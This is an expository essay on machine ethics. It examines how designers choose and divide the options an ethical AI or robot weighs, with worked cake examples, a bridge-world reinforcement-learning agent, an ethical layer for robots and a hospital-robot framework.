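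In the cake example, giving scores 4 and eating scores 2. Suppose you could also cut the cake in half and share it. Half a cake may satisfy more than half of a child's hunger, and eating together is a pleasure in itself. So let your niece's reduced hunger count 2 for sharing, each person's enjoyment 1, and the pleasure of company 2. The theft still counts 1 against sharing, as it does against giving. Sharing then scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 5, which is higher than giving. If half a cake did exactly half the good and half the harm, sharing would score 3, the average of the other two, and giving would still win. Throwing the cake away is also possible, and scores −1 because it wastes food.

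| Options listed | Balances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| eat, give | 2, 4 | giving is required |
| eat, give, share | 2, 4, 5 | sharing is required |
| eat, throw away | 2, −1 | eating is required |

In the last row, the graph implies that you must eat the cake in front of a hungry child, even though all its weights are correct.

Alcaraz and colleagues stipulate that the options together cover everything the agent can do. A designer could meet that condition just by adding the option "do something else". But sharing the cake and throwing it away would then both count as "something else", and no single balance fits both.

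Leaving an option out can also be a moral decision. Whenever you spend money on yourself, you could have given it to people in extreme poverty. The philosopher Stephen White objects to making people justify every such purchase against that alternative, because this treats them as responsible for all the suffering they could have prevented. A designer who agrees might leave charity off the machine's list of options. The designer would then be taking a side in a dispute about how much morality demands, before the machine had weighed anything.

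### Two actions from an ethicist

In GenEth, the ethicist who describes a dilemma also supplies its two possible actions. This works for a question such as whether to notify an overseer that a patient has refused a pill. But a nurse would probably ask the patient why, or come back in half an hour, and the program can't consider either action.

GenEth's test for contradictions can't detect the omission of a better action, because each verdict is only about which of the two listed actions is better and can be true even when a third is better than both. The ethicists who tested GenEth judged the same pairs of actions as the program, so their agreement with it is no evidence that the pairs were well chosen.

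### From single steps to acts

A reinforcement learning agent starts with a complete list of options, but each is a single action, too small to assess on its own. In Dargasz's bridge world, the agent can move in four directions, pull someone out of the water or stay where it is. Whether a step to the left is part of a rescue depends on what comes before and after it. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore assess a step by the policy it belongs to, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every state. A step that brings an immediate penalty can still be right if it is part of the best policy.

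Dargasz connects steps to acts by identifying each obligation with the set of action sequences that would fulfil it. Let $T_\varphi(s)$ be the set of actions that begin at least one such sequence for obligation $\varphi$ in state $s$. How the agent finds this set depends on the kind of obligation:

- For a moral goal, such as rescuing someone, a trained policy $\pi_\varphi$ selects one action, so $T_\varphi(s) = \{\pi_\varphi(s)\}$.
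- For a moral constraint, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, the set contains every action that is sufficiently unlikely to violate it.

Two obligations $\varphi$ and $\psi$ conflict when they have no next action in common:

$$T_\varphi(s) \cap T_\psi(s) = \varnothing$$

Suppose the agent is standing next to someone on the bridge while someone else is drowning. The rescue policy selects "down", which would knock the person off the bridge. The constraint allows only the other five actions, so the two obligations conflict. If the agent follows the constraint, it chooses whichever of the five best helps it deliver its parcel. In Dargasz's example, it steps left, towards the parcel's destination, and does not rescue the drowning person.

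Waiting a step can be part of a good rescue, as the needless pushes in Dargasz's main test showed. The set for rescuing leaves out waiting because the policy allows only one next action in each state.

Comparing only next actions can also hide a conflict. If one duty requires the agent to go south-east and another requires it to go south-west, both may begin with a step south, and the agent will not detect the conflict until the routes separate. Three constraints can also conflict when no two of them do. If one allows only moving left or right, another only moving right or waiting, and a third only moving left or waiting, every pair has an action in common, but no action satisfies all three.

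The agent in Dargasz's experiments acted successfully on such sets, but it did not have to work out which sequences of steps amount to a morally significant act.

### Robots that generate their own options

A robot in a real room has many possible moves. One early design divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and simulated the result of going to each square. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a later version simulated only a sample of the possibilities. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) explains that the full grid was practical only because the experiment was highly constrained. In most settings, it would be hard to choose a suitable grid and too slow to simulate every square.

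Their own robot has a separate ethical layer, which checks what the ordinary controller wants to do:

1. The controller proposes tasks, each of which is a place to walk to.
2. A simulation predicts the paths of the robot and of a person nearby.
3. If the person would get too close to danger under every proposed task, a planner adds three more. One is the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time to intercept them, and the other two are evenly spaced further along.
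4. The layer simulates the new tasks and selects the best of all the candidates by a version of Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience to orders, then the robot's own safety.

The third step is the important one for acquiring options. Earlier ethical layers could only veto what the controller proposed. But a robot can also do wrong by failing to act, and to avoid that it may need an option unrelated to its current goal.

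The planner's three points come from a rule of thumb written for this one situation, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not generalise well. They suggest that a later planner could sample the possible behaviours intelligently. Every task is a place to walk to, so shouting a warning is never an option. The planner also runs only when somebody is in physical danger, so it would not run if every proposal invaded someone's privacy but put nobody in danger.

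Bremner and colleagues demonstrated the system with two robots, one standing in for the human. They also used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to verify that the module that selects the task obeys Asimov's laws. This is a much stronger guarantee than most machine-ethics systems offer, but it covers only the choice among the tasks the module receives. Even if the module follows the laws, a person could still walk into danger because the planner never proposed the task that would have helped.

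Simulating one action at a time is another limitation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which verified a model of an earlier engine of this kind, notes that such a system cannot predict when an action will leave only unethical actions available later. The bridge-world agent's test for conflicts has the same limitation.

### Filtering the options with principles

Other designers start with a fixed list and remove options from it. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Kevin Baum, Holger Hermanns and Timo Speith imagine a hospital robot that looks after three patients. Its two options are always to answer a patient's request or to recharge its battery. Moral principles first narrow these down.

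| Situation | Options that remain |
|---|---|
| The request is high priority | answer |
| The request is low priority, and the battery is too low to serve it and get back to the charger | recharge |
| Anything else | answer or recharge |

The robot then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility, choosing at random if options tie. If several principles apply, the robot follows the highest-ranked one. Principles of equal rank may permit different options and leave the robot with nothing to choose from, so designers who want it never to stop working must avoid such combinations.

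This procedure requires the robot to know how urgent each request is. Baum, Hermanns and Speith deliberately withhold that information, because patients might exaggerate to get quicker service. The robot has only probabilities, so it can't apply the filter. They therefore replace the two stages with a single score for each option $o$:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{(\omega,\psi)} P(\omega)\cdot r(\psi) \;+\; EU(o)$$

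The sum covers every possible situation $\omega$ and every principle $\psi$ that applies in it and permits the option $o$. $P(\omega)$ is the probability of the situation, $r(\psi)$ is the importance of the principle, and $EU(o)$ is the option's expected utility.

Suppose a robot's battery is low and there is a 5% chance that a request is an emergency. The principle about high-priority requests has an importance of 100, and the one about recharging has an importance of 10. Answering gets 0.05 × 100 = 5 and recharging gets 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so if their expected utilities are equal, the robot recharges. Baum, Hermanns and Speith accept that the combined score cannot guarantee a rescue attempt whenever there is the slightest hope. For especially dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, they would let the filter override everything else, even if that sometimes left the system with no permitted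 action.

Neither version can add an option, because both only filter an existing list. A robot without enough power to help could call a nurse, but only if that option is already on the list. Baum, Hermanns and Speith propose the framework and illustrate it with this example, but they did not build the robot.

### How finely to divide the options

Even a designer who has thought of everything the agent could do must decide how to divide it into options. The same act can be described as drinking something, drinking water, or drinking the water of someone who is dying of thirst. Reasons to drink something and reasons to drink water need not compete, because the agent can do both at once. This is why options are usually required to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

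Those two conditions are not enough, as a well-known puzzle shows. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish. Suppose accepting and finishing scores 5, declining scores 0, and accepting without finishing scores −3. "Accept" and "decline" are exclusive and exhaustive, but accepting has no single balance, because it is worth 5 or −3 depending on whether he finishes.

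Many philosophers would weigh only maximal options, which specify everything under the agent's control that could affect the verdict. On this view, called maximalism, a less specific act, such as accepting, is permissible if it is part of a permissible maximal option, so the professor may accept if finishing is a real option for him. But maximalism does not settle whether something he could do but predictably won't counts as an option. Designers face the same difficulty with a robot that could finish a task but usually stops halfway.

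Fully specified options quickly become too numerous to manage. In the bridge world, six possible actions at each of the 15 steps that a swimmer survives make about 470 billion sequences. A designer has to group sequences that do not differ in any morally relevant way, which requires knowing which differences are relevant, so the options and the considerations have to be worked out together. For example, eating the cake with a fork and eating it with your fingers look like the same option until somebody mentions that your mother is watching your table manners.

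### What happens when one option becomes two

Dividing an option too finely can distort some methods of weighing. Suppose a method counts an option as permissible if the reasons for it weigh at least as much as the reasons for all its alternatives combined. The reasons for giving a cake away weigh 4, and the reasons for each way of eating it weigh 2.

| Ways of eating on the list | Weight for giving | Combined weight for the alternatives | Is giving permissible? |
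|---|---|---|---|
| eating | 4 | 2 | yes |
| with a fork, with fingers | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | yes, just |
| with a fork, with fingers, with a spoon | 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | no |

Listing eating with a spoon as a separate option has made it wrong to feed a hungry child. Comparing giving with one alternative at a time avoids this, because giving's 4 is greater than eating's 2 however many times eating is listed. The additive rule of Alcaraz and colleagues also avoids it, since each option's balance depends only on its own reasons.

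Splitting an option can still cause errors in their graphs, because each consideration bears on only one target. If a designer divides eating into two options, the promise, your enjoyment and your mother's release all need a second copy, and the graph grows from seven considerations to ten. If the designer forgets to copy the release, eating with your fingers scores 2 for the promise and 2 for your enjoyment. That ties with giving, so you may eat the cake with your fingers but not with a fork.

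Splitting an option also affects random tie-breaking. If giving and eating tie, a machine that picks at random gives the cake away half the time, but only a third of the time once eating is split into two options.

Designers who add an option also need to know which existing reasons apply to it. Suppose two children are in a burning building, and you would suffer the same burns whether you carried out one or both. The burns seem to be a reason against saving both, but not a reason for saving only one. In *Reasons for and reasons against* (2018), the philosopher Justin Snedegar denies that reasons against an option are simply reasons for its alternatives. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, defends the view that they are by comparing options two at a time. If reasons are differences between options, the equal burns don't matter when choosing between saving one child and saving both,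 but they still count when the alternative is to save nobody.

A normative graph gets the same result by subtraction, provided the designer enters the burns against both rescues. In the cake example, the theft likewise counts 1 against giving and 1 against sharing, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A designer who added sharing but forgot to enter the theft against it would score sharing at 6 instead of 5.

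### Available options and permissible ones

The options in a graph are all the acts available to the agent, right or wrong, and weighing them determines which are permissible. A filter would leave out acts that seem obviously wrong. Under the additive rule, this does no harm if the act would have lost anyway, but the designer has to be sure of that in every case the graph covers. For example, pushing through a crowd is usually wrong, but it may be the best thing a hospital robot can do when a patient has stopped breathing.

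Training cases are the exception, because there people supply both the available options and the verdict, and the two may not fit together. Someone who thinks you should share the cake might mark both eating it and giving it away as impermissible if sharing isn't listed. No set of weights can reproduce that verdict under the additive rule, since one of the listed options always has the highest balance and so counts as permissible. Designers should still let people answer "none of these" and then ask what the agent should have done instead. Any act they name belongs on the list, but if they can't name one, the case may be a true dilemma, in which everything the agent could do is wrong.
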